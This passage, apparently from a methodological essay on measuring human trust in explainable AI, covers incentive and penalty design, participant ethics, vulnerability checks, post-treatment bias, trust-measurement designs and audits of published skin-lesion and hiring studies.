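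2. *Set the base pay.* She considers the minimum wage, the platform's recommendations, payments in similar studies and the difficulty of the task. A pilot study shows how long the task takes and whether people find the pay fair.
3. *Design the bonus.* She decides on the total amount and whether it depends on performance, completion or chance. If it depends on performance, she also chooses how to measure performance and how to convert it into money, for example with a fixed sum above some level of accuracy or a payment for each correct answer.
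4. *Ask participants for feedback.* After the task she asks whether the pay was fair and whether the bonus motivated them.
5. *Reflect on the design.* She considers whether the payments did what she wanted and how they might have influenced the results.

Kaur and colleagues also provide a template for reporting these choices. It covers the purpose, the hourly base rate and the reasons for it, the largest possible bonus, the rule for calculating the bonus, and the average and median amounts that participants received. Readers could then work out much of what an error cost participants, which is often impossible now.

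One of the framework's two case studies is a published experiment in which people planned trips with help from an AI and earned £8 an hour plus 20p for each correct answer. Kaur and colleagues considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, to discourage people from following it blindly. They decided against this because the researchers wanted to measure appropriate reliance, and the bonus would have encouraged it. Likewise, a researcher studying trust can pay people for good outcomes, but if she pays them for following or rejecting the AI as such, their choices no longer show what they think of it.

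The other case study, of a hate speech experiment that paid £9 an hour with no bonus, is less helpful for creating vulnerability. Kaur and colleagues recommend a bonus for passing comprehension checks, so that participants read the long instructions. The bonus might well make participants more attentive, but they would still lose nothing if the AI made an error. They could follow all five steps and still be in the same position as the volunteer with a flat fee.

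Anyone who uses the framework to study trust should make it an aim in step 1 that participants lose something when the AI makes an error. The feedback in step 4 can't replace a vulnerability check, because participants give it after the task and it is about their motivation. The framework is still mainly a list of sensible questions. Kaur and colleagues applied it on paper to the two experiments, and acknowledge that they can't judge the effects of the hate-speech redesign without repeating the study.

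### Ethical limits

A stake has to matter to participants, but the researcher also has a duty not to harm them. When the stake is money, the easiest way to do both is to pay everyone fairly for their time and put only an additional sum at risk. Kaur and colleagues treat fair compensation as an ethical obligation, and a deduction that took someone below a fair wage would violate it. The researcher should put less at risk if she recruits people who depend on such work for their income, since losing an expected £10 isn't trivial to them even if they are paid a fair wage.

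Before people agree to take part, they should know what could cost them money, how much each error costs and the most they could lose. They don't need to know which recommendations are wrong, or how many. They should also be able to leave without losing pay for the time already spent, because a person who can't afford to leave hasn't freely accepted the risk.

Some researchers threaten a loss and then don't impose it. In Abbaspour Onari and colleagues' experiment, participants learned after the test that they would receive the full £2.50 regardless of their performance. The 13 with the most points received another £1. Kaur and colleagues describe a similar case in which participants heard that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus, but everyone got it.

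When researchers announce a penalty they won't apply, people make decisions as if money were at stake, and nobody loses any. A university ethics board approved the mushroom experiment, but the participants agreed to false terms, and those who worried about losing £2 did so needlessly. The practice also damages later research. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues recruited highly active members of the platform Prolific, who have probably taken part in many other studies. Once such people learn that researchers don't carry out their threats, they have good reason to doubt the next penalty, and they may then fail the second condition in an experiment where the losses are real.

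Refunding real losses afterwards has the same problem. If participants know about the refund, they have nothing to lose, and if they don't, the researcher has deceived them. It seems better to impose a small loss honestly than to threaten a larger one and not impose it.

Researchers should set separate limits on fear and distress because extra pay doesn't undo them. A researcher using virtual heights should exclude people with a serious fear of heights, tell the others that they may seem to fall, and remind them that they can take the headset off at any time. Lost effort can also upset people more than the researcher expects, particularly if they think failure reflects on their ability.

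In a debriefing, the researcher should explain how she calculated the payment, which of the AI's errors were deliberate and whether anything she told participants was untrue. She should also correct any dangerous beliefs they may have picked up. For example, de Brito Duarte and colleagues built their poor AI by reversing the labels of 30% of the mushrooms it learned from, so a person who spent ten minutes with its advice should not leave thinking she has learned which mushrooms are safe to eat.

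### A worked payment scheme

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people trust a credit model more when it explains its scores. Participants act as loan officers and judge 20 old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. All 20 have high scores, so the model recommends lending every time, and it is wrong about three of them.

The session lasts 40 minutes and everyone receives £8, which is £12 an hour. Participants earn a separate balance of £3 by completing a short preliminary task, and only this balance is at risk. The £8 already pays them for their time on that task.

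For each application, participants lend or refuse. If they refuse, their balance doesn't change. If they lend and the borrower repays, they gain 10p. If they follow a wrong recommendation to lend, they lose 40p, which is two minutes' base pay. By the formula for when following the AI pays, they should lend only if they think the chance of repayment is above 40 / (10 + 40), or 80%. The model is right on 17 of the 20 applications, or 85%, so following it is slightly profitable on average.

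Refusing gives participants a safe alternative, which they didn't have in the mushroom experiment with the two penalties. The size of the loss can therefore affect what they do. To find out whether it does, the researcher can assign people at random to three versions of the scheme:

| | No stakes | Small stakes | Large stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a right recommendation | No change | +10p | +20p |
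| Following a wrong recommendation | No change | −40p | −80p |
| Final balance after following all 20 | £3.00 | £3.50 | £4.00 |
| Lowest possible final balance | £3.00 | £1.80 | £0.60 |
| Highest possible final balance | £3.00 | £4.70 | £6.40 |

The large-stakes version doubles both the gain and the loss, so the threshold stays at 80%. Doubling only the loss would have raised it to 80 / 90, or about 89%. People who cared only about their average earnings would then have had reason to refuse more loans, even if their opinion of the model was the same.

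Each group should include some people who see explanations and some who don't. The session then runs as follows:

1. The consent form states the £8, the £3 and the price of a wrong recommendation. It promises that deductions will never exceed the £3 balance.
2. Participants complete the preliminary task and see the £3 appear on the screen.
3. They practise on ten other applications with no money at stake. The model is wrong about one or two of these, so they have seen that it can fail.
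4. They answer a question such as "You follow a high score and the borrower doesn't repay. What happens to your balance?" Anyone who gets it wrong reads the rules again.
5. The researcher carries out the vulnerability check, including the question of whether participants believe that she will really make the deductions.
6. Participants rate their trust in the model, judge the 20 applications and rate their trust again.
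7. They learn the results, receive their money and read the debriefing.

Participants see the results only after the second rating, so bad results can't lower their ratings of the model. But they also don't watch their balance fall, which might have made the losses feel more real. A researcher who cares more about making the losses feel real could show the balance after each loan and rely mainly on the first rating.

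If people in the large-stakes group lend less often, they may simply dislike risking 80p on anything. A gamble on marbles with the same gains and losses, like Bohnet and Zeckhauser's, would help show whether that is the whole explanation.

The answers to the vulnerability check also show whether the stakes worked. The two groups with money at risk should say they would mind a wrong recommendation more than the group without stakes does. The researcher can test this in a small pilot before paying for the full experiment. If people in the pilot barely notice 40p, she could use fewer applications and charge more for each error. With ten applications, two of which come with a wrong recommendation, she could charge £1 for following a wrong recommendation and pay 25p for following a right one. The threshold would still be 80%, and nobody could lose more than £2.

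## What may be concluded when the check is passed, failed or divided

A participant's answers to the vulnerability check limit what a study can claim from her rating of the AI:

| Answers to the check | What the rating can support | What the study can still report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would mind a failure, and thinks both failure and success realistic | A claim about trust or distrust | How far people trust the AI with stakes of this size |
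| Thinks nothing the AI might do would be bad for her | A claim about perceived quality or confidence | Whether people find the AI accurate, useful or easy to understand |
| Would mind a failure, but thinks it impossible | A claim about confidence | How many people think the AI infallible, and whether explanations add to their number |
| Would mind a failure, but thinks success impossible | A claim that she expects failure | How many people have written the AI off, and why |

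People who fail the check may still trust the AI in some sense, as the woman trusts her friend on an ordinary day, but the study can't show that they do. It can still show whether explanations helped them make better decisions, since that doesn't depend on whether they had anything to lose.

A failed check can itself be a finding. People who think an AI can't fail have little reason to watch for its errors. If explanations raised the number of such people from 5 to 25 in 100, that would probably matter more than a small rise in the average rating.

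An officer who is certain that every high score is wrong will choose the lowest point on any trust scale, and a longer questionnaire would add nothing. Theorists might disagree about what to call her attitude. Vereschak and colleagues use "distrust" where positive expectations are missing. Jacovi and colleagues' formal definition of distrust also seems to fit her if she refuses to use the scores for this reason, but their check requires her to consider success realistic. It is safest to report only that she expects the model to fail.

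### Passing does not show that someone trusts the AI

Suppose two loan officers fear a default and think the credit model is sometimes wrong. One lends on its high scores because she expects most of them to be right. The other expects them to mislead her, so she goes through the applicants' accounts by hand. Both pass the check, but only the first trusts the model.

Their behaviour shows the difference only because the bank lets them choose. Vereschak and colleagues make a similar point about a patient who follows a doctor's advice because there is no other option. They add that a patient who trusts the advice may not be able to afford the treatment.

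Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in their position paper *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that researchers should keep to Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also matter. Researchers may therefore be wrong to infer reliance from high questionnaire ratings alone, or to infer trust only from seeing people follow a system.

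Two experiments that set out to measure trust illustrate the confusion between trust and reliance. Lai and Tan asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine, and measured trust by how often they followed the AI's predictions. People followed them more often when given explanations. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure trust in a university admissions algorithm, and found that explanations made no difference. The results could differ because of the measures or because of the tasks. An experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues gives more direct evidence that trust and reliance are different, because participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

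Another behavioural measure, weight of advice, records how far people move from their own estimate towards the AI's. If the officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and settles on 20%, she has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Scharowski and colleagues would call this reliance, although some researchers have used it to measure trust.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) instead treats ratings and reliance as two kinds of trust, perceived and demonstrated, as in the mushroom experiment with the two penalties. The disagreement is partly about words. Miller, a co-author of Jacovi's, counts reliance as demonstrated trust only if participants face a risk, know about it and can choose whether to rely on the machine. Reliance under those conditions is much better evidence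 of a trusting attitude than obedience to a bank's rules. Miller also recommends asking people about their trust, because if they use a system but say they don't trust it, their behaviour alone won't reveal the problem.

### Three designs for measuring demonstrated trust

Miller describes three designs for testing how explanations affect trust. All of them vary how good the AI is, because a rise in trust is desirable only if the AI is trustworthy. An explanation of a poor model should make people trust the model less.

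In the within-subject design, which Huber and colleagues used, each participant gets to know two AI agents with the help of explanations. One agent is better than the other, perhaps because the researcher has added random errors to the other's answers. For each new task, the participant then chooses which agent will do it, without seeing either agent's answer. If one type of explanation leads people to choose the better agent more often than another type, it has helped them see which agent deserves more trust. But a participant who trusts neither agent must still choose one, so her choices show which agent she prefers, not whether she trusts it.

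The between-subject design avoids this problem. Each participant meets only one agent, good or bad, and chooses whether to let it do a task or do the task herself. Her choice depends partly on how good she thinks she is at the task. In the mushroom experiment, for example, participants kept most decisions for themselves although the AI was much more accurate. A researcher who uses this design should therefore also ask participants how well they expect to do alone.

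Schmidt and Biessmann's design uses a single AI and varies whether its individual recommendations are right. Their trust score is

*T* = *I*(participant, AI) / *I*(participant, truth),

where *I* is the mutual information between two sets of answers, or how much we learn about one set by seeing the other. (They also divide both quantities by the time the participant took, but this cancels out.) A score above 1 is supposed to mean too much trust, and a score below 1 too little.

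Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions, agreeing with the AI on 90 and with the truth on 80. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the disagreements are split evenly between them, the two quantities are 0.53 and 0.28 bits, so *T* is about 1.9. This seems reasonable for someone who adopts many of the AI's errors. But suppose an expert answers all 100 questions correctly without help, while the AI gets 80 right. Her *T* is 0.28, which is supposed to mean far too little trust, even though she didn't need the AI. Mutual information is also the same for someone who always agrees with the AI and someone who always says the opposite.

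Miller objects that the score measures agreement, not reliance. He suggests hiding the AI's answer and letting participants choose between the AI and themselves, as in the between-subject design. The researcher still has to know the right answers, which isn't always possible.

Even a well-designed study supports claims only about stakes like its own. Miller thinks small bonuses and game points create enough risk to measure trust. In one of his laboratory experiments, participants made their own leaderboard and asked to take part again without pay to climb it. They clearly cared about the points, but Miller warns against concluding from such results that people would trust the same system in a high-stakes decision.

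### Testing whether trust is warranted

None of the measures so far shows *why* people trust an AI. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. Trust is warranted, in their sense, only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
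2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more trust changes because of step 2, the more of it was warranted. To isolate that effect, the researcher needs a comparison group whose model stays the same. Suppose the average rating falls from 5.0 to 4.0 among people whose credit model got worse, and from 5.0 to 4.7 among people whose model didn't change. Only 0.7 points of the first group's fall are due to the worse model, and the other 0.3 might be due to boredom.

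If trust doesn't change at all, the obvious interpretation is that it depended on something other than the model's quality, such as the look of the interface, and was therefore unwarranted. But several things could hide a real connection:

- *People may not notice the change.* Suppose the researcher cuts the model's accuracy from 95% to 85% and each participant sees 20 new cases. The worse model makes three errors on average, but about 18% of participants will see one or none, which is what they would expect from the better model.
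- *The change may affect a different contract.* If the model becomes less fair but no less accurate, people who trust it only to be accurate have no reason to change their minds.
- *The scale may have no room left.* Someone who already rates the model seven out of seven can't give it a higher rating when it improves.
- *Changes may cancel out.* A handicapped model might be simpler, so that some people trust it more because they understand it better, while others trust it less because of its errors.
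- *The evidence may arrive later.* Suppose an officer trusts the credit model because auditors test it every January. If a researcher secretly makes it worse in March, her trust won't change until the next audit. It is still warranted, because the auditors would report the worse results and she would then trust the model less.

A researcher testing explanations needs a good model and a bad one, each with and without explanations. If explanations raise trust by half a point for both models, they have made people more trusting but no better at judging which model to trust. Miller goes further and writes that "Without manipulating trustworthiness, we are not truly measuring trust." This seems too strong, because a researcher who can't change the model can still measure how much people trust it, even though she can't tell how much of that trust is warranted.

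### When only some participants pass

In most studies, some participants will pass the check and others won't. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 100 people, only one of which sees explanations of a credit model's scores. Sixty people in each group pass a check on how much they would mind a loss and how likely they think it is. The average ratings, out of 7, are:

| | People per group | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
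| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 60 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Did not pass | 40 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 4.12 | 4.58 | 0.46 |

Of the 0.46-point rise in trust, people who passed the check account for only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 points. The other 0.40 points, or 87% of the total, come from people who believed they had nothing at stake or thought the outcome was certain. A paper that reported only the bottom row would probably say that explanations increased trust by about half a point.

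The researcher also can't conclude that explanations *don't* affect trust. If ratings within each of the four subgroups have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval for everyone runs from about 0.12 to 0.80, so the overall rise is statistically significant. For those who passed, it runs from about −0.33 to 0.53, which includes zero but also includes effects larger than the overall one. The researcher can say that explanations raised ratings among people who saw no risk, and that she found no clear effect on trust among those who did.

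She can't conclude that feeling vulnerable made people less responsive to explanations, because those who passed may also have been, for example, more cautious or more experienced with credit. She would have to vary the stakes at random to find out whether vulnerability has this effect.

### Why the check belongs before the explanation

The comparison among the 60 who passed in each group is fair only if the explanations did not affect who passed. Explanations might convince some people that the model never fails and others that it can succeed. If the researcher checks after giving the explanations and drops everyone who fails, she may be comparing different kinds of people.

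This can happen even if the same number pass in both groups. In the following example, nobody's rating depends on whether they see explanations:

| Type of person | Number per group | Rating | Passes without explanations? | Passes with explanations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 50 | 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Enthusiast | 10 | 6 | Yes | No, now thinks errors impossible |
| Sceptic | 10 | 2 | No, thinks success impossible | Yes |
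| Never vulnerable | 30 | Any | No | No |

Without explanations, the steady people and the enthusiasts pass, and their average rating is 4.75. With explanations, the steady people and the sceptics pass, and their average is 4.08. Although 60 people pass in each group, explanations seem to have reduced trust by 0.67 points, even though they changed no one's rating.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this kind of bias can be of any size and in either direction. They demonstrate it with an experiment in which some participants learned that Donald Trump had named Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court judge, as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This lowered their support for keeping her in her Colorado post by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who afterwards placed Eid's politics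 close to their own, the same information seemed to raise support by 0.26 points.

The information had made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing it were more conservative themselves than those who felt close to her without hearing it. This meant the two groups were no longer comparable. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals used data collected after the treatment in ways that could cause this kind of bias. They add that a statistical test showing no difference in who passed can't rule out the bias.

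The remedy is to do the check before anyone sees an explanation. In the payment scheme for the credit model, the practice applications must therefore come without explanations. The researcher can repeat the check later to see whether explanations changed people's sense of risk, but she shouldn't use the later answers to decide whom to include. She also shouldn't use the check to select people when comparing the different stakes, because participants in that scheme already know their stakes when they answer the check's questions.

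Asking people early about what could go wrong may make them read the explanations more suspiciously. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a yes-or-no outcome, an early check alone can't establish even the direction of the effect that explanations would have had without those questions. To establish it, the researcher has to assume something about how the questions influence people, for example that they only ever lower ratings.

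One solution is to randomly assign participants to answer the check either before or after the explanations. If the average ratings of *all* participants in the two groups differ, the timing of the questions has influenced the ratings. Blackwell and colleagues also provide a way to calculate how much the conclusions would change if the questions had influenced a given share of people. However, splitting the participants makes each group smaller. In a Kenyan study with this design, 188 people answered a question about the security of their land before hearing a campaign speech, and 187 answered it afterwards. In both groups, the speech seemed to have a larger effect on people who felt insecure, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the groups.

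Two recent studies found that the timing of such questions made little difference, but both were about political attitudes, and questions about losing money may be harder to put out of mind. Where possible, it seems best to do the check in a separate session a few days earlier.

### What a paper should report

A paper that claims to measure trust in an AI should tell readers:

- how it defines trust, who the trustor is and which contract they trust the AI to keep;
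- what participants stood to gain and lose, and what they could do instead of relying on the AI;
- the questions in the vulnerability check, the limits for passing and when participants answered;
- how many people in each group failed each condition;
- the results for everyone, for those who passed and for those who didn't, with confidence intervals;
- ratings and behaviour separately, with a description of the behaviour (Vereschak and colleagues define "reliance" as following a recommendation in one passage and as asking for one in another);
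- any changes to the trust questionnaire, and statistics on whether its items still belong together;
- how accurate the AI really was, and whether the researchers varied its accuracy.

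## Judging published evaluations of explainable AI

Few papers report all of this, so readers usually have to work out from the methods section whether a study measured trust.

### Reading a methods section

Suppose an abstract says that explanations increased users' trust in a credit model. The reader can test the claim in five steps:

1. *Restate the claim.* Jacovi and colleagues separate three aims of explanations: making the AI more trustworthy, raising trust in an AI that deserves it, and raising distrust in one that doesn't. The reader should note which of these the paper means, and which contract it has in mind.
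2. *Find the trustor.* An introduction may discuss patients although the participants are healthy members of an online panel.
3. *Compare what happens to participants when the AI is right and when it is wrong.* The payment rules usually appear near the description of the participants. If participants end up equally well off in both cases, the first condition fails, unless they had some other reason to mind.
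4. *Look for reasons to find both outcomes realistic.* Participants may have seen the AI succeed and fail in practice trials, or received a figure for its accuracy.
5. *Look for questions about any of this.* Authors often put their questionnaires in an appendix.

Each condition then gets one of three verdicts: met, not met or not shown. If participants earned 10p for each correct decision but were never asked whether they cared about the money, the first condition is "not shown". Most of them probably cared a little, so it would be unfair to treat the study like one that paid a flat fee. Even a flat fee doesn't prove that participants had nothing at stake, since doctors who try out a diagnostic tool in front of colleagues may care a great deal about looking foolish.

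Readers are most likely to go wrong at step 3, because "incentivised" in an abstract means only that some payment depended on something. The payment may have depended on finishing the survey, or on a judgement that was no harder when the AI made errors.

### Four common kinds of evaluation

In the simplest evaluations, participants rate their trust in an AI after a trivial task. For example, they see a photograph of a cat, the AI's label "cat" and perhaps a heat map of the pixels that influenced the label. This fails the first condition because participants would lose nothing if the label were wrong. They also don't depend on the AI, because they can identify the cat themselves.

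Such ratings are still useful for comparing versions of a system. If people rate a model two points lower when its explanations are full of jargon, the designers have learned something about those explanations with little effort.

Other studies measure how convincing or satisfying users find an explanation. These usually fail the first condition too, and an explanation can convince a user by matching her idea of good reasoning while misdescribing what the model did. That isn't enough for what Jacovi and colleagues call "intrinsic" trust, which comes from seeing how the AI reasons. The user must understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches her prior idea of good reasoning. If she has no such idea, as with most people looking at a medical scan, she has nothing to compare the model's reasoning with. Expertise in machine learning doesn't necessarily help, since Jacovi and colleagues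 cite an experiment in which even data scientists, who had some mathematical understanding of the models, came to trust them without good reason.

One argument for these ratings is that people will ignore an explanation they can't follow, however accurate it is. Asking them is the obvious way for a developer to find out whether they can follow it.

A third kind of evaluation tests simulatability, how well a user can predict the model's output for a particular case. For example, participants study explanations of a credit model's past scores and then guess what it will recommend for 50 new applicants. This is a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for deciding whom to lend to. The score should be compared with a baseline. If the model recommends lending to 40 of the 50, someone who always guesses "lend" will be right 80% of the time, so an average of 84% with explanations isn't impressive.

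Simulatability studies fail the first condition even when they pay participants for correct guesses. A participant who predicts that the model will wrongly recommend a bad borrower earns her bonus because the model makes that mistake. She could earn every bonus from a model that was always wrong in the same way. She does have something to lose if the model is erratic, so the payment could support a claim about trust in the model to behave predictably, but not about trust in it to be right.

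Simulatability has a better defence than the first two methods. Jacovi and colleagues think the goal of trust is to anticipate what the AI will do, and simulatability tests whether users can. But they point out that the test assumes trust exists rather than verifying it. It also gives little information about contracts that no single output can reveal, such as protecting privacy. And users may predict well because of something other situations lack, such as a good interface, so Jacovi and colleagues consider it dangerous to rely on simulatability alone.

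The last kind reports the model's accuracy on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. There is no trustor here, so neither condition can hold. Accuracy is evidence of trustworthiness, and Jacovi and colleagues call the trust that people base on such evidence "extrinsic". They say it is, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme, which depends on three assumptions:

- the data represent the cases the user will meet, and their labels are correct;
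- the world has not changed much since someone collected the data;
- the metric measures the contract, so that a good result means the AI can keep to it.

A credit model that is right about 95% of a test set may still fail a self-employed applicant who applies during a recession and wants fair treatment. But researchers can design test sets for particular contracts, for example to compare a model's performance for two large racial groups. A paper on trust should report the results of such tests too.

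### The ERASER datasets

Jacovi and colleagues illustrated their complaint with ERASER, the collection of language datasets that they sorted by reading effort and by the seriousness of an error. They assumed that a person has to label each text and receives advice from a model trained to do the same. The reading times below are rough estimates at 240 words a minute, with three-quarters of a word per token:

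| Dataset | Average tokens | Reading time | Effort boundary | Classed as only a test of language skills? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16 | 3 seconds | Below | Yes |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 28 | 5 seconds | Below | Yes |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 1 minute | Below | Yes |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 327 | 1 minute | Below | No |
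| MovieReviews (whether a review is favourable) | 774 | 2½ minutes | On it | No |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3,583 | 11 minutes | Above | No |
| Evidence Inference (results of clinical trials) | 4,761 | 15 minutes | Above | No |

They count "two to three" suitable datasets, presumably because MovieReviews is a borderline case, with an average length equal to the boundary they give.

Reading time can overstate how much a person depends on the AI. Someone who already knows the answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't need to spend 11 minutes reading the text, and someone who doesn't know it may find it by searching for a word. In FEVER, reading time can understate that dependence, because a journalist could lose her job for printing a false claim even if she could have read the evidence in a minute. Jacovi and colleagues recommend using only cases that involve both considerable effort and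 vulnerability. This rule is too strict, given what they concede about easy tasks with high stakes.

The classification also isn't a vulnerability check, since it wasn't based on asking users, and neither of its two measures covers the second condition. A person might face a 15-minute text and a terrible outcome and still believe the model never makes mistakes.

Using the Evidence Inference dataset does not by itself justify a paper's claim about trust. A doctor who misreads a trial report when choosing a treatment could harm a patient, but a crowd worker who labels the same report for a flat fee loses nothing by misreading it. The classification is more useful for ruling studies out. If participants judged three-second texts that exist only to test language models, and nobody paid them for being right, the reader can usually conclude that they had nothing to gain or lose.

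### What older studies put at stake

The survey by Vereschak and colleagues gives the best picture of how researchers studied trust in AI before Jacovi and colleagues published their argument in March 2021. It covers 83 papers from 2005 to early January 2021, and in all of them a person made the final decision with an AI's help.

Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and more than half of those used a definition that mentioned vulnerability. The 22 papers used 11 different definitions. Eight of these mentioned positive expectations and only three mentioned vulnerability, but two of the three were the popular definitions by Lee and See and by Mayer and colleagues. The 61 papers that did not define trust were a larger problem than those whose definitions left out vulnerability.

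The survey also counted what participants stood to lose:

| What was at stake | Studies | Share of 65 quantitative studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something real | 20 | 31% |
| – of which money | 12 | 18% |
| – of which money, with deductions for errors | 4 | 6% |
| Something virtual | 48 | 74% |
| – of which harm to the participant, such as a simulated car crash | 29 | 45% |
| – of which game points or similar penalties | 11 | 17% |
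| – of which harm to someone else | 9 | 14% |

Another 12 studies had no element of vulnerability. The first and fourth rows add up to 68, so at least three studies must have used both real and virtual stakes. Vereschak and colleagues list three studies with lost time and two with lost effort besides the 12 with money, which add up to 17, not the 20 given for real stakes. They also give the number of quantitative studies as 65 in one place and 66 in another. None of this changes the conclusion that about two-thirds of the studies put nothing real at stake.

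Many participants also had little basis for judging whether the AI might fail. In 49 of the papers, they had no experience with either the system or the task. In 30 studies, the researchers told them whether each decision had been right, so they could infer whether the AI had been right.

In the later review by Kaur and colleagues, about 54% of the papers mentioned a bonus, compared with 18% for money in the older survey. This difference may not mean that practice has improved, because the two reviews aren't really comparable. Kaur and colleagues included only studies with crowd workers, whom researchers often pay bonuses, and they didn't restrict their review to trust.

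### What researchers in the field say

In spring 2025, specialists in explainable AI met at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, to improve how they evaluate explanations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on the seminar, in *Explainability in Focus*, includes a talk by Stumpf called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?". One of her answers was that many researchers never test their explanations on people. She also said the field lacks consistent measures of understanding, satisfaction, trust and reliance.

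The technical measures aren't consistent either. Another participant, Timo Speith, presented early results from a review of 160 publications. He had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, some of which were the same property under different names. He recommended that researchers say whether they are measuring people's understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. Papers on trust would benefit from similar precision, because someone may believe one output while having a low opinion of the system that produced it.

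The seminar listed what was missing from an existing taxonomy of evaluation criteria. The list included trust, calibrated trust, reliance, cognitive load, user satisfaction and several others, but not vulnerability. If researchers respond by adding a trust questionnaire to studies that have no stakes, they will produce more ratings like the volunteer's.

Stumpf and colleagues usefully recommend checking that an explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning before testing it on users. They also recommend measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually do. If people overestimate their understanding, the explanation may be persuasive without being informative.

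### An audit of a skin-lesion study

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 418 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers were careful in many respects. They preregistered their hypotheses, published their data and materials, and chose a sample that resembled the population in sex, age and region.

Participants judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. For each, they saw a photograph of the lesion, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. They then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Different groups learned different things beforehand. A low-information group, for instance, saw no example predictions, while a limitations group saw that blurring or rotating a photograph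 could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

*What was at stake?* Everyone received £7.20, which is £12 an hour for the planned time. The 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy over the 15 cases could earn another £1.50. That averages 15p per participant, or 45 seconds' pay. More importantly, an error by the AI didn't in itself make participants worse off. Someone who correctly guessed that the AI was right about nine of the 15 cases did just as well as someone who correctly guessed 12. Only an error that a participant didn't expect could lose her the bonus, and if it surprised everyone equally, it wouldn't change who was in the top 10%.

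In real life, the person with the most to lose would be someone whose melanoma the AI missed, but none of the participants was checking their own skin. Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that the subject may have felt remote to many participants.

None of the listed measures covers whether a wrong prediction would be bad for the participant. One question was about personal experience with cancer, which might identify people who cared more, but caring more isn't the same as having something to lose. The accuracy ratings provide some evidence on the second condition. They averaged 72 out of 100, so most participants evidently thought the AI could be wrong. The researchers also checked that everyone understood the bonus before starting.

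So the first condition is not met by the payment and not shown in any other way. The ratings themselves suggest that participants were judging quality. Their trust ratings correlated at 0.93 with their trustworthiness ratings and at 0.87 with their accuracy ratings. The limitations group rated its trust 6.3 points higher than the low-information group did, and its accuracy estimates were 5.9 points higher. After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the differences were 5.7 and 5.6 points. Whatever the introduction did to "trust", it did almost exactly the same to people's opinion of the AI's accuracy. (It may seem odd that learning about limitations raised both. But this group also saw examples and the other didn't, which may be the reason.)

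Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance, and found that the set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance for the trust ratings. Some of this follows from how the distance is calculated. If everyone answered 80 whatever they saw, they would be perfectly calibrated on a set in which the AI was right 12 times out of 15, and 20 points out on a set in which it was right nine times. The set would then explain all the variation in the distance, although nobody had noticed any difference between the sets. In the actual study, the set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

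The study supports the claims that telling lay people about an AI's limitations, with examples, changed how good they thought its predictions were, and that 15 cases didn't make their ratings any better calibrated. It doesn't show how far people would trust the AI when their own safety or well-being was at stake.

### An audit of a hiring study

A recently published evaluation may not reflect recent practice. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, published by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues in 2026, reports a hiring experiment whose data they collected in August and September 2022.

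The study's 218 participants read the CVs of six fictitious applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm gave each applicant a percentage score for how well they suited the job. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40 points too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how grades, work experience and other features had affected the score. All participants then gave each applicant their own percentage score and rated their trust in the algorithm from 1 to 5.

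*What was at stake?* Psychology students took part for course credit, and the paper reports no performance-based payment. Nobody was going to hire or reject the applicants, and their "true" suitability was the average opinion of six graduate students rather than how well they did in the job.

*For whom?* Every error was a score that was too low, which in real life would mainly hurt the applicant. A recruiter who passed over a good candidate would probably never find out, like the loan officer who refuses someone who would have repaid. Repeating the study with working recruiters might therefore not meet the first condition. Scores that were too high would be a better test, since a recruiter has to deal with the results of a bad appointment. About 40% of the participants had experience of selecting applicants, and allowing for it made no difference to the main results, but that experience doesn't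 mean they had anything to lose in the experiment.

*Did researchers ask participants about the stakes?* Hunsicker and colleagues asked who was responsible for the consequences of the task, from "me" to "the algorithm", but they didn't ask whether the task had any consequences that participants would mind.

Trust ratings averaged 2.97 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. Participants had nothing at stake, so the difference is evidence only that they noticed the errors and thought less of the algorithm.

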